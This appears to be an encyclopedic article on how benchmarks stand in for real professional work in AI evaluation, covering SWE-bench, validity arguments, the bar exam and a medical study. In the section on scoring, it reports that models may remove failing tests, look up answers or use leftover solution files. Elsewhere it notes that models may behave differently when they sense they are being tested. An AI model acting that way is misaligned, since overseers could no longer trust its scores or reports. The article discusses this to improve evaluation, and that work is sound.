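# Proxy tasks and real-world goals in evaluating AI on professional skills

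## Benchmarks, proxy tasks and the goals they stand for

A benchmark, in artificial intelligence (AI), is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method that researchers use to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks now cover professional skills, such as repairing software, answering medical exam questions or reviewing contracts. The people who read the scores mostly care about real-world goals. A software company, for example, wants programs that work and that its engineers can still maintain next year, and a hospital wants its patients to get the right treatment. The tasks in a benchmark are proxy tasks, which people measure because they expect them to indicate something harder to measure. Every benchmark also needs a grader to determine whether an answer counts as a success. The grader may be a set of automated tests, a human expert or another AI model.

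In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and treated each as a task and a metric that together represent some "phenomenon". In GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write a short answer, and the metric is whether that answer exactly matches the correct one. Exact matching was the most common scoring method, used at least in part by about 81% of the benchmarks, while 17% used a model as judge and 13% used human ratings. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

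ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, served as a proxy. Hardly anyone needs a machine that sorts pictures into its particular categories. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that researchers valued ImageNet because they took a high score as evidence that a model could recognise things in general. That inference can be wrong. For example, image classifiers are much more likely to recognise a cow on grass than a cow on a beach.

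### Why use a proxy at all

Evaluators use proxy tasks mostly because the real-world goal is slow and expensive to observe. It may take years to find out whether a program was useful, and by then the model that wrote it is obsolete. The research group Epoch AI ran models through all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, in little more than an hour per model on a single large machine, and nobody had to read the answers. Grading by people costs more, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes grading by trained reviewers as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

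Proxies also make it possible to compare models under the same conditions. Engineers at a working company fix a given bug only once, but a benchmark can freeze the code at one moment and give every model the same starting point. Because the code depends on other software that keeps changing, Epoch AI publishes packaged copies of the whole environment for nearly every task. In robotics, *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) says that a benchmark on real robots measures performance directly but needs hardware, a reset and scoring for every trial. It adds that a simulated score stands for real performance only once it agrees with real trials.

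The remaining reason for using proxy tasks is safety, which is decisive in some fields. A hospital should not have to let a model treat patients to discover that it recommends the wrong dose. Testing a change on a copy of a bank's payment system avoids the harm that a faulty change to the live system would cause.

### From ability to software that people value

For programming, a chain of five links connects what a model can do with what most people want from it:

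1. Ability: the model can do work of this kind, given suitable tools and instructions.
2. A passed task: the model's answer satisfies the grader of a benchmark.
3. Accepted work: a colleague who is responsible for the code agrees to take the change.
4. Released software: the change reaches users as part of a product or a new version.
5. Used and valued software: people run it, and it does something for them that is worth the cost.

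Most software projects have a definite procedure for accepting changes. The code is kept in a repository, a shared store that also records its history. To propose a change, a contributor opens a pull request. On GitHub, as the guide *About pull requests* explains, reviewers can comment on the proposal line by line, automated checks run against it, and the contributor revises it in response. The maintainers, who look after the project, then either reject the pull request or merge it into the shared code.

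Any of these links can break while the others hold. A capable model may fail a task because of its scaffold, the program that supplies its tools and instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved between 2.7% and 28.3% of one set of programming tasks, depending on the scaffold. A change may pass every test, but a maintainer may still object to it because it duplicates code already in the project or ignores the project's conventions. Maintainers may merge a good change into a product that the company then cancels. Plenty of sound, finished software finds no users. Most benchmark scores measure the second link, and how far along the chain a reader needs evidence depends on the decision they have to make.

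### One SWE-bench task, step by step

Much of the evidence about programming comes from the benchmark SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from the public history of 12 open-source projects in the programming language Python. One of its tasks, number 11099 from the web framework Django, is simple enough to follow without knowing how to program.

It began with a real bug report, or "issue". Django has a rule for which usernames a website should accept: letters, digits and a few signs such as @ and the hyphen. A user, Robert Grosse, in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, pointed out that the rule also let through a name that ended in a line break, the invisible character that the Enter key produces. Two accounts could then look identical on the screen. The cause was one symbol at the end of the rule. These are the old and the new versions, as OpenAI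 prints them:

```
before:  ^[\w.@+-]+$
after:   ^[\w.@+-]+\Z
```

The square brackets list the permitted characters, and the plus sign after them means "one or more of these". The dollar sign means "the name ends here", but in Python it also allows one line break after the end, which `\Z` does not. Django had separate rules for unaccented and international letters, so the repair changed two lines.

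In the benchmark, the model receives the text of the bug report and Django's entire code from just before the repair. It has to find the right place in the code and write a change. It does not see the human repair or the tests that will be used to grade its change.

Those tests are small programs that came with the original pull request or were already in the project. Some must fail before the repair and pass after it. Debian's *test_validators.py*, an archived copy of Django's test file from after the repair, contains two tests that each give the rule a list of bad usernames and check that it refuses every one. Both lists include "trailingnewline" with a line break at the end. The lists in Debian's copy from an older release lack that entry. The new tests fail on the old code, because the rule accepts that name, and pass on correctly repaired code.

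Other tests must keep passing, to show that the change has not broken something else. In the same file, for example, tests check that Django rejects passwords that are too short, too common or entirely numeric. Jimenez and colleagues found that the median SWE-bench task has 51 tests that must keep passing.

Each task is scored all or nothing. If a model fixed the rule for international letters but missed the one for unaccented letters, one of the two new tests would still fail, and the task would count as unsolved. The benchmark score is the percentage of tasks solved.

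The tests check only behaviour, so a model could pass by copying the slightly different rule that Grosse had proposed, with another symbol at the start as well, because the two rules accept and refuse the same names. But the benchmark has no counterpart to one step in the real repair, when a reviewer noticed that the contributor's tests did not cover a line break at the beginning of a name. The ticket lost its "needs improvement" mark only after the contributor looked into that case and revised the pull request.

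### How the tasks were chosen

Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests and selected those that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each human repair, and kept only the cases where the software installed and ran properly and at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. The average code base has about 438,000 lines, and the average human repair added or removed 33, so much of the difficulty lies in finding where to make the change.

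Many of these tasks turned out to be unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI and the benchmark's creators produced a cleaner subset, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to examine 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately scored each task from 0 to 3 for two faults: a bug report too vague to act on, and tests that would reject a valid solution. The most severe of the three scores counted, so a single developer could remove a task. This procedure and a check for other major problems eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, leaving roughly 540. From these OpenAI selected 500, keeping as many as possible of those that would take a developer more than an hour and choosing the rest at random.

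The filter was deliberately strict and changed what the benchmark covers. GPT-4o had solved 16% of the original set with the best scaffold available, and it solved 33.2% of Verified. Part of that gain came from easier tasks, but its scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the filter had removed impossible ones. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that about 90% of the remaining tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour and that nearly half come from Django alone. They also point out that most engineers don't work from clear descriptions with unambiguous solutions day to day. This mismatch seems hard to avoid, because an automatic grader needs a well-defined answer and much professional work consists of deciding what the answer should be.

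### From puzzles to paid projects

Programming benchmarks have moved towards real work in stages. HumanEval, from 2021, consists mainly of self-contained puzzles that a few lines of code can solve, and tests whether a model can turn a short description into a working function. Programming contest problems became prominent next, as a harder test of algorithmic reasoning that still had a clear statement and an automatic check. SWE-bench moved the task into large existing code bases in 2023, when the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of it. By February 2026 the best score on the Verified subset was 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting its own results there, citing faulty tests and models that had seen the answers in training. In ProgramBench, released by the same team in May 2026, models build whole programs from scratch. Other benchmarks test whether an AI's work would be worth what a client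 paid a freelancer for the same project.

### Proxies, samples and component skills

A proxy task differs from a work sample and from a test of a component skill. A work sample is a piece of the real job, done under the usual conditions and judged by the usual standard of success. A component skill is one of several abilities the job requires. Psychologists who study hiring have long drawn similar distinctions. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) quotes Wernimont and Campbell's 1968 objection to using tests as "signs" of a predisposition when employers could look at samples of behaviour instead. US rules on hiring tests, the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* in the Code of Federal Regulations, also distinguish a representative sample of a job's content from a test of knowledge, skills or abilities, which may be defensible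 in certain circumstances even if it is not such a sample.

A driving theory exam tests a component skill of driving. It measures quite directly whether people know what the signs mean, which drivers need to know, but someone can get a perfect score without ever having touched a steering wheel. The exam becomes a proxy, and a weak one, only when somebody takes a pass to mean that the person can drive.

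A flight simulator is different because the pilot performs the whole task, from take-off to landing, without a real aircraft. This makes it a proxy in the full sense. However realistic the cockpit looks, the result is useful only if pilots who do well in the simulator also do well in the air, and someone has to establish that separately. People accept such proxies because some tests, such as handling an engine fire, would be too dangerous in a real aircraft.

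The road test comes closest to a sample, because the candidate drives a real car on real streets among other drivers. Yet it lasts perhaps forty minutes, and the candidate knows that an examiner is watching. A pass is strong evidence that the candidate can drive that route competently. If an insurer uses it to predict how the same person will drive alone at night two years later, the test is a proxy. Whether a test is a sample or a proxy therefore depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw as well as on the task.

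By this standard HumanEval measures a component skill, writing short functions. SWE-bench combines a sample with a substitute. Its bug reports and code bases are real, so its material is a sample, but only of small repairs to a dozen popular Python projects. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) argues that no collection could be a sample of everything, and compares "general" benchmarks to a museum that claims to contain the whole world. SWE-bench's grader is a substitute because it uses a list of tests in place of a reviewer like the one at Django who asked for another look. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledged this gap in their original paper, writing that passing tests cannot guarantee reliable performance, since code from language models was often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than what people write.

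## What an evaluation is for, and what that requires of it

Whether a benchmark is good enough depends on the decision it informs. A coding assistant can pass tests without writing reliable code, but a buyer choosing between two assistants can still compare their test results if the gap between passing tests and writing reliable code is about equally wide for both. A company that plans to let one of them change live software overnight needs to know how reliable that assistant's code is, so the same benchmark may be useless to it.

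Nine governments and the European Union wrote *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guidance for outside evaluators. They advise evaluators to establish first why they are running an evaluation, since the reason affects everything from the choice of benchmark to the reporting of results. Evaluators should then define what they are measuring and record whether each benchmark measures it directly, is only conceptually related to it, or predicts a later outcome.

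The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had taken the same position in January 2026, in a draft on automated benchmarks that begins with defining objectives. In its announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST concedes that such benchmarks cannot meet every objective, though they may suit organisations short of time or expertise. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces another draft, a four-stage method for building a custom assessment from an organisation's own objectives.

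### Five purposes

People test AI on professional skills for at least five reasons: to rank models, to track progress, to decide whether to deploy a system in a particular job, to forecast economic effects, and to check whether a model has a dangerous ability. The table shows what each purpose requires. Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model to perform at its best, including prompts, tools and computing budget.

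| Purpose | Tasks | Elicitation | Grader | Statistic | Worse error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | The same for every model, and hard enough to separate them | Equal effort for each model | The same for every model | Difference in score, with its margin of error | Naming a winner because of noise or an unequal set-up |
| Tracking progress | A stable set, from very easy to very hard, that models have not seen in training | The best available at each date, with a record of changes | Unchanged over time | Trend on a scale whose units keep their meaning | Mistaking a change in the test for a change in the models |
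| Deciding on deployment | A sample of the employer's own work, awkward cases included | The set-up that staff will actually use | Whoever answers for the work, or a grader that agrees with them | Failure rate over repeated runs, and the cost of failures | Usually, approving a system that does harm |
| Forecasting economic effects | A mix that reflects how people spend their paid hours | Whatever ordinary firms will use and pay for | Buyers, through what they accept | Time or money saved after checking and correction | Depends on who is planning for what |
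| Checking for a dangerous ability | Steps that the harm requires, plus the whole task where this is safe | As strong as a determined attacker could manage | Experts who also record near misses | Best result over many attempts | Missing an ability that the model has |

When ranking models, it is hard to say what counts as treating them equally. The International Network recommends grading every model's answers in exactly the same way. Prompts are harder to standardize, because a prompt that works badly with one model reveals little about what that model can do. An evaluator should therefore adapt the prompt to each model when the aim is to find the most capable one, but keep it constant when the aim is to learn how models respond to that particular prompt.

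Average scores are a poor guide to whether a system is ready to deploy. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, with each task repeated five times. Accuracy had risen steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability had improved only marginally. Reliability here includes consistency between runs, robustness to rewording and a model's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail. The comment also objects that accuracy counts a wrongly formatted answer and a deleted production database equally. It suggests that a system with 90% accuracy may be suitable for assisting a person but inadequate for working alone. These findings are preliminary and come from a limited set of benchmarks, but the distinction between assisting and working alone does not depend on them.

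Even for a single purpose, which error is worse can depend on who is using the evaluation. In the International Network's example of software that screens job applications, one employer mainly wants to avoid missing strong candidates, while another wants to keep weak ones out. Likewise, a forecast that is too low is worse for a ministry planning support for displaced workers, while one that is too high is worse for an investor.

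When an evaluation tests for dangerous abilities, missing one is nearly always worse than raising a false alarm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on DualChem, a Scale AI benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risk from models in chemistry. A benchmark usually tests the model by itself, while an uplift study comes closer to measuring the harm by comparing people who have the AI with people who have, say, only an internet search. In November 2026, NIST asked for comments on a draft about such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI.)

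The requirements conflict, so one benchmark can't serve all five purposes well. Tracking progress requires keeping the tasks unchanged for years, which gives their answers time to leak into training data. A safety evaluator should spend heavily to get a model's best performance, but an employer that did the same would be testing a system its staff will never use.

### One score of 80%, read five ways

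Suppose that a model solves 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a score of 80%.

Ranking a model means comparing its score with another model's. Suppose the first model solves 400 tasks and a second solves 390. Most tasks provide no information about which model is better, because both models solve them or both fail. If the first model alone solves 40 tasks and the second alone solves 30, the first model's lead may well be luck, since 70 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time. If the second model had solved only 250 tasks, there would be no real doubt about which model is better at this kind of repair.

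Now suppose that the best score a year earlier was 60%. Models have clearly improved at these tasks, but the size of the improvement depends on how one counts. The score rose by 20 points, and the number of failures fell by half. If the best score a year later is 93%, progress looks slower in points, because the gain is only 13, but faster in failures, which fall by about two-thirds.

A company considering whether to deploy a model might imagine 100 bugs that would each take an engineer one hour to fix. If checking the model's work takes 15 minutes per bug and the engineer redoes the 20 failures, the total falls from 100 hours to 45. This assumes that the engineer notices every failure, that the company's bugs resemble those in the benchmark, and that a change which passes the tests is acceptable. The last assumption is doubtful, since maintainers who reviewed such changes for METR, an independent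 evaluator, would have rejected many that passed the tests.

The pattern of failures matters too, as the Princeton researchers point out. If the model always fails on the same 100 tasks, staff can learn which kinds of work to keep for themselves. If it solves every task four times out of five, they can't, and the model would get only about a third of the tasks right five times in a row.

An economist would have to know how much of a programmer's job consists of such repairs. To use invented figures, if repairs took up 15% of the job and the 55% time saving held everywhere, programmers would save about 8% of their working time. A real forecast would need measured figures, as well as estimates of how many firms adopt the tool and what people do with the hours they save. The benchmark provides none of these.

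Repairing software and attacking it require some of the same skills, such as finding a fault in a large code base. For safety, a model's score of 80% on a repair test mainly rules out the argument that it lacks these skills. The score doesn't show that the model could break into a company's network, because that also involves getting past defences and avoiding detection, which no repair task requires.

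### Ruling an ability out

AI companies have used benchmarks as upper bounds on what their models can do. They argue that if a model fails at something easier than a dangerous activity, it can't carry out the activity itself. This argument holds only if any system capable of the dangerous activity could also pass the easier test, and if the model failed because it lacked the ability and not because of how the evaluators ran the test.

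Failing an easy proxy task can be much stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when elicitation is strong. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator starts with even odds that a model has the ability. Under strong elicitation, a model with the ability would pass the proxy 98% of the time, and a model without it would pass 60% of the time. A failure then cuts the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to about 5%. A pass raises it only to 62%, because many models without the ability also pass. If the pass rates under weak elicitation are instead 60% and 40%, a failure lowers the probability only to 40%.

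The same asymmetry applies to ordinary jobs. A model that can't fix a one-line bug, even with good tools and many attempts, is not ready to run a software project, but being able to fix the bug doesn't mean it could run the project well.

Strong elicitation takes work. GPT-4's results on one set of programming tasks varied tenfold with the scaffold, so a careless set-up could have made the model look almost incapable. The number of attempts also matters. A model that succeeds at a task once in five tries has an average score of 20%, but an attacker who can make ten independent attempts and recognise a success will get at least one about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The International Network therefore recommends choosing statistics that fit the objective, such as average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case figures for risk. It also advises evaluators to tune prompts on one set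 of tasks and report results on another, since tuning on the final test would inflate the score. A model may also behave differently when it picks up cues that it is being tested, and prompt tuning does not reliably solve this problem.

It is also less safe with AI than with people to assume that a difficult skill requires some easier one, because AI systems combine abilities differently from humans. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) imagines a bat scientist who assesses humans and finds astonishing vision but atrocious biosonar. Similarly, a model might fail at a task every human chemist finds trivial and still be able to give dangerous help with chemistry.

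Tests also stop setting an upper bound on ability as models improve. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, maxed out tests that the company had used to rule out certain advanced abilities in earlier models. Anthropic turned to a survey of 16 of its own researchers, who said that the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. That may have been the best evidence available, but outsiders have reason to distrust a company's survey of its own staff about its own model. Harder tests could restore the upper bound, but establishing how people perform on them is slow. If two specialists each attempted 50 new 32-hour tasks, they would spend 3,200 hours before anyone had tested a model.

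### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Psychologists faced the same difficulties with tests of people. They came to use "validity" to mean the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. In a 1955 paper on "construct validity", Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl dealt with qualities such as anxiety, which no single observation can establish. They proposed working out what a theory of the quality predicts, such as how anxious people will behave under pressure, and checking whether the scores fit those predictions. They argued that researchers validate an inference from a test, not the test itself. Samuel Messick later broadened validity into a judgement about how well evidence and theory support both the conclusions people draw from a score and the actions they take because of it.

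Whether an AI benchmark is valid depends on what people conclude from its scores. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school maths questions. They are more cautious when people interpret the same scores as evidence of "logical reasoning", since the problems also test reading comprehension and arithmetic.

### From a score to a decision

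Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, turned this view of validity into a procedure in work that began in the early 1990s. Anyone who wants to use a score first writes out the whole argument that leads from the answers to the decision. They then look for evidence for each premise, and concentrate on the ones most open to doubt. The argument typically has four steps. Here they are for the claim that a model with 80% on SWE-bench Verified can do a software engineer's work, so that a company should use it in place of an engineer:

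1. Scoring: when the grader records a pass, the model has really repaired the bug.
2. Generalisation: the model would do about as well on other tasks of the same kind, and on another run.
3. Extrapolation: a model that does well on such tasks would also do well in the actual job.
4. Decision: since the model can do the job, the company should give it the job.

Scoring fails if the tests are wrong or the model games them. The International Network warns of models that look up answers online, remove failing tests or find solution files left in the test environment. Evaluators can block internet access, read records of what the model did and compare the automatic grader's scores with human judgements on a sample of answers. The evidence on SWE-bench Verified is mixed, since OpenAI reported faulty tests even after developers had screened the tasks.

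Generalisation is partly a matter of statistics. With 500 tasks, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points in either direction if the tasks were a random sample from a larger collection, but nearly half of them come from Django. NIST's report AI 800-3 (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate "generalized accuracy", meaning accuracy on a wider population of questions than those in the benchmark, and tests the method on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. The method can account for some questions being harder than others, but it can't make up for a kind of task that the benchmark leaves out. Contamination is a further threat, because an AI model trained on the answers may do worse on new tasks.

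The weakest step is extrapolating from benchmark scores to the whole job. Besides repairing code, engineers find out what users need, decide what not to build, review each other's code and work with design choices made years ago. A benchmark of well-described repairs covers none of this, so adding more repairs would not strengthen the extrapolation. Comparing scores with a criterion, an independent measure of how well the model performs in real work, would give stronger evidence.

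Whether a model can do a job doesn't settle whether to use it. A model that could do the whole job might still be the wrong choice if it were too expensive to supervise, or if nobody would take responsibility for its mistakes. A company might also sensibly give only the repairs to a model that can't do the whole job.

Each step in the chain adds doubt. Someone might be 95% confident in the scoring, 85% in the generalisation, 30% in the extrapolation and 80% in the decision, in each case assuming the earlier steps hold. Multiplying these gives about 19% confidence in the complete argument. If they claimed only that the model can repair small bugs in popular Python projects, they would need just the scoring and the generalisation, and could be about 81% confident.

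Kane's method doesn't settle how much evidence is enough, and people will disagree about how well supported each step is, but it does show which premises nobody has defended.

### How 445 benchmarks were justified

The review by Bean and colleagues suggests that undefended premises are common in AI research. They began with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. They then checked the language model GPT-4o mini against human labels on a sample of 50 and used it to screen the papers, which left 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each, they recorded how its creators had defined the concept, chosen the tasks, scored the answers and supported their claims.

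About 22% of the papers did not define what they were measuring. Among those that did, 48% of the definitions were contested, as is common with ideas like "harmlessness". About 12% of the benchmarks took their tasks entirely from convenience samples (datasets that were easy to get), and another 27% did so in part. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the other 84% had little way of knowing whether a two-point lead was due to chance. Just over half (53%) presented evidence that the benchmark measured the intended concept, and 31% compared it with a more realistic setting, which is the kind of evidence needed to extrapolate beyond the benchmark.

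Convenience samples can mislead in ways that are easy to overlook. The AIME, an American mathematics contest, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that people can handle on paper. Bean and colleagues describe working with larger numbers as a weakness of language models, and a benchmark that reuses AIME questions would not predict how well a model does this.

Their eight recommendations follow from these findings. Benchmark creators should:

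- define the concept and say which aspects they leave out
- prevent unrelated skills, such as producing a required format, from affecting the score
- choose tasks that represent the whole range
- acknowledge the limitations of any dataset they reuse
- test for contamination and hold some tasks back
- report uncertainty and use statistics to compare models
- analyse the errors that models make
- justify the benchmark's relevance to real applications

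They offer these as a checklist and don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference, including some that get the most attention. More importantly, a benchmark can work even if its paper doesn't justify it well, because a crude test with a vague definition may still rank models correctly.

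### Order and amount

Defenders of benchmarks have good evidence in their favor, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in different subjects. Lewis compares this to intelligence tests, where people who do well on one task also tend to do well on quite different ones. If most benchmarks partly measure something in common, the flaws of any single one matter less, and a buyer could use almost any of them to learn roughly which models are stronger.

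Lewis accepts the argument for ranking by score, but not for measuring the size of the differences. If one person gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but we wouldn't conclude that they are 50% better. Claims about the size of a difference require a scale on which every step means the same increase, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI capability.

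The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines roughly 50 benchmarks and 200 models into a single scale, illustrates the problem. It uses this formula:

```
score = σ( α × (C − D) )
```

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The factor α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 100%. If α is 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73% when its capability is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 95% when it is three units higher. Going from 88% to 95% therefore takes the same increase in capability as going from 50% to 73%.

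That equality comes from the choice of curve. A straight line with cut-offs at the bottom and top fits the data about as well, according to a comparison by Epoch AI that Lewis cites. On the straight line, the step from 50% to 73% is more than three times as large as the step from 88% to 95%. Both versions put the models in the same order on that benchmark.

Lewis thinks the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall picture and worries more that benchmarks change along with the models. The index shows progress speeding up in 2024, around the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers also released many new benchmarks around then in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which these models were good at. Lewis estimates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Some of the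 acceleration may therefore come from the tests, although Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive.

Measuring in real units doesn't solve the problem either. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability grew in proportion to the time horizon, that one update would be a greater advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis admits that this comparison may be unfair. The estimates are very uncertain at such lengths, and if the model must succeed 80% of the time, the update is only 40% as large as all earlier progress. Employers also pay by the hour, so a longer horizon might track economic value even if it doesn't track ability. Lewis grants that this helps a little, but notes that a model that can do eight-hour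 tasks can't necessarily do a day's work.

In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Lizka (2026) objects to looking for speed-ups and turning points in charts of benchmark scores, because most scores have no natural units. Lizka considers data on usage and economic impact generally more meaningful, though they arrive later and are harder to collect. Lewis likewise regards economic indicators as the least bad summary of how much AI has changed.

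The case for crude benchmarks is strong when the goal is to rank models, at least when the models are far apart in ability and the buyer's needs are broad. It is weaker for people who need to know how capable a model is, such as forecasters, or whether it meets a threshold. A hospital that knows only that one model is the best of five can't tell whether it is good enough to advise on doses, and a safety team can't tell whether this year's model has become dangerous just from knowing that it is stronger than last year's.

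## Which exams and tasks can stand for a profession

AI companies have often used licensing exams to compare their models with professionals. The exams seem well suited to this because medical boards and state bars already rely on them when deciding who may practise, thousands of people sit them every year, and a machine can mark the multiple-choice parts.

The bar exam tests whether a lawyer knows the rules of evidence. Clients who trust a newly qualified lawyer assume that someone who knows these rules can also interview a nervous witness, keep track of a case for two years and tell when to settle. The exam barely tests these abilities, but the assumption is reasonable because people who have the knowledge tend to have the abilities too. By the time they pass, they have usually spent years in classrooms, argued with other students and worked in an office where somebody corrected their mistakes.

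Exams also leave out skills that every candidate has. They are meant to separate people who should practise from people who shouldn't, and a question that everyone answers correctly doesn't help with that. No bar exam checks whether candidates remember what a client told them the day before, or whether they would notice that a page of the contract is missing.

The authorities that set the exams don't rely on them alone. In the United States, doctors also need a medical degree and a period of supervised work in a hospital, and most states require lawyers to have a law degree and pass a character check. Doctors and lawyers can also lose their licences for bad work.

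A professional exam score may not predict a language model's other job skills the way it does a person's. Models learn mostly from text, and textbooks, practice questions and worked answers cover exam subjects unusually well. Suppose 90% of people who pass a medical exam can also take a useful history from a patient. That figure depends on how medical schools train people, and it would change if they stopped teaching students to talk to patients. We can't use it to estimate how likely a model with the same exam score is to be able to take a history. The model may be worse or better at it, so evaluators have to test this skill directly.

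### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, around the top 10% of test takers. The exam consists of multiple-choice questions, essays and two practical exercises, such as drafting a memo. The score was above the pass mark in every jurisdiction that used the exam, and many people took it as a sign that AI was close to doing lawyers' work.

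In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez examined the claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. That figure appeared to be based on results from a February sitting, where an unusually large share of candidates had failed the previous July. Compared with a July group, GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile. Martínez estimated that it was around the 62nd percentile among first-time takers and around the 48th among those who passed. On the written parts, it was at about the 15th percentile of those who passed. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the essays were graded.

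GPT-4 is long obsolete and its percentile no longer matters much, but the correction shows how much a percentile depends on the comparison group. The model's score stayed at 298, but its ranking fell from exceptional to average when it was compared with different people. The correction also showed that the model did worst on the essays and practical exercises, the parts of the exam most like legal work.

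Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had made a more basic objection within days of GPT-4's release. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), they argued that professional exams put too much weight on subject knowledge and too little on practical skills, which are harder to test in a standard format. Language models are best at subject knowledge, so the exams exaggerate how close a model is to doing the job. They recommended studying professionals who use language models in their work. They also suspected that GPT-4 had seen some test questions during training.

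Exams are still useful as a first filter because they test knowledge the job requires. A legal assistant that doesn't know the deadline for an appeal is dangerous however well it talks to clients, and an exam is an easy way to find that out. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model is ready to practise, and how much weaker depends on what else the job requires. The best evidence on this comes from medicine.

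### Medical knowledge in the hands of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether language models help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors separately listed the conditions that could explain each case.

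The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth, the control group, used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. Each person chose a course of action in up to two scenarios and named the conditions they had considered.

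When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

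The conversations show where the knowledge got lost:

| Cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the person's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Part of the loss came from what people told the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the first message left out information the model needed. The person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

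The rest of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant, and people had to decide which to believe. The conditions they finally listed were relevant 38.7% of the time, hardly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. One person explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

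Doctors train for years to close these gaps. They learn to ask about symptoms, because patients don't know which ones matter, and to explain what the patient should do next. Writers of licensing exams can mostly assume that doctors have these skills, but they were the weak point of these models.

The researchers also checked whether tests without human participants would have revealed the problem. They first tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the human pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with them. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the questions on a topic correctly while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. Using a language model to play the patient didn't work well either. The simulated patients named a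 relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Across the ten scenarios, their success rates at naming conditions were unrelated to those of real people, and their success rates at choosing a course of action were only weakly related.

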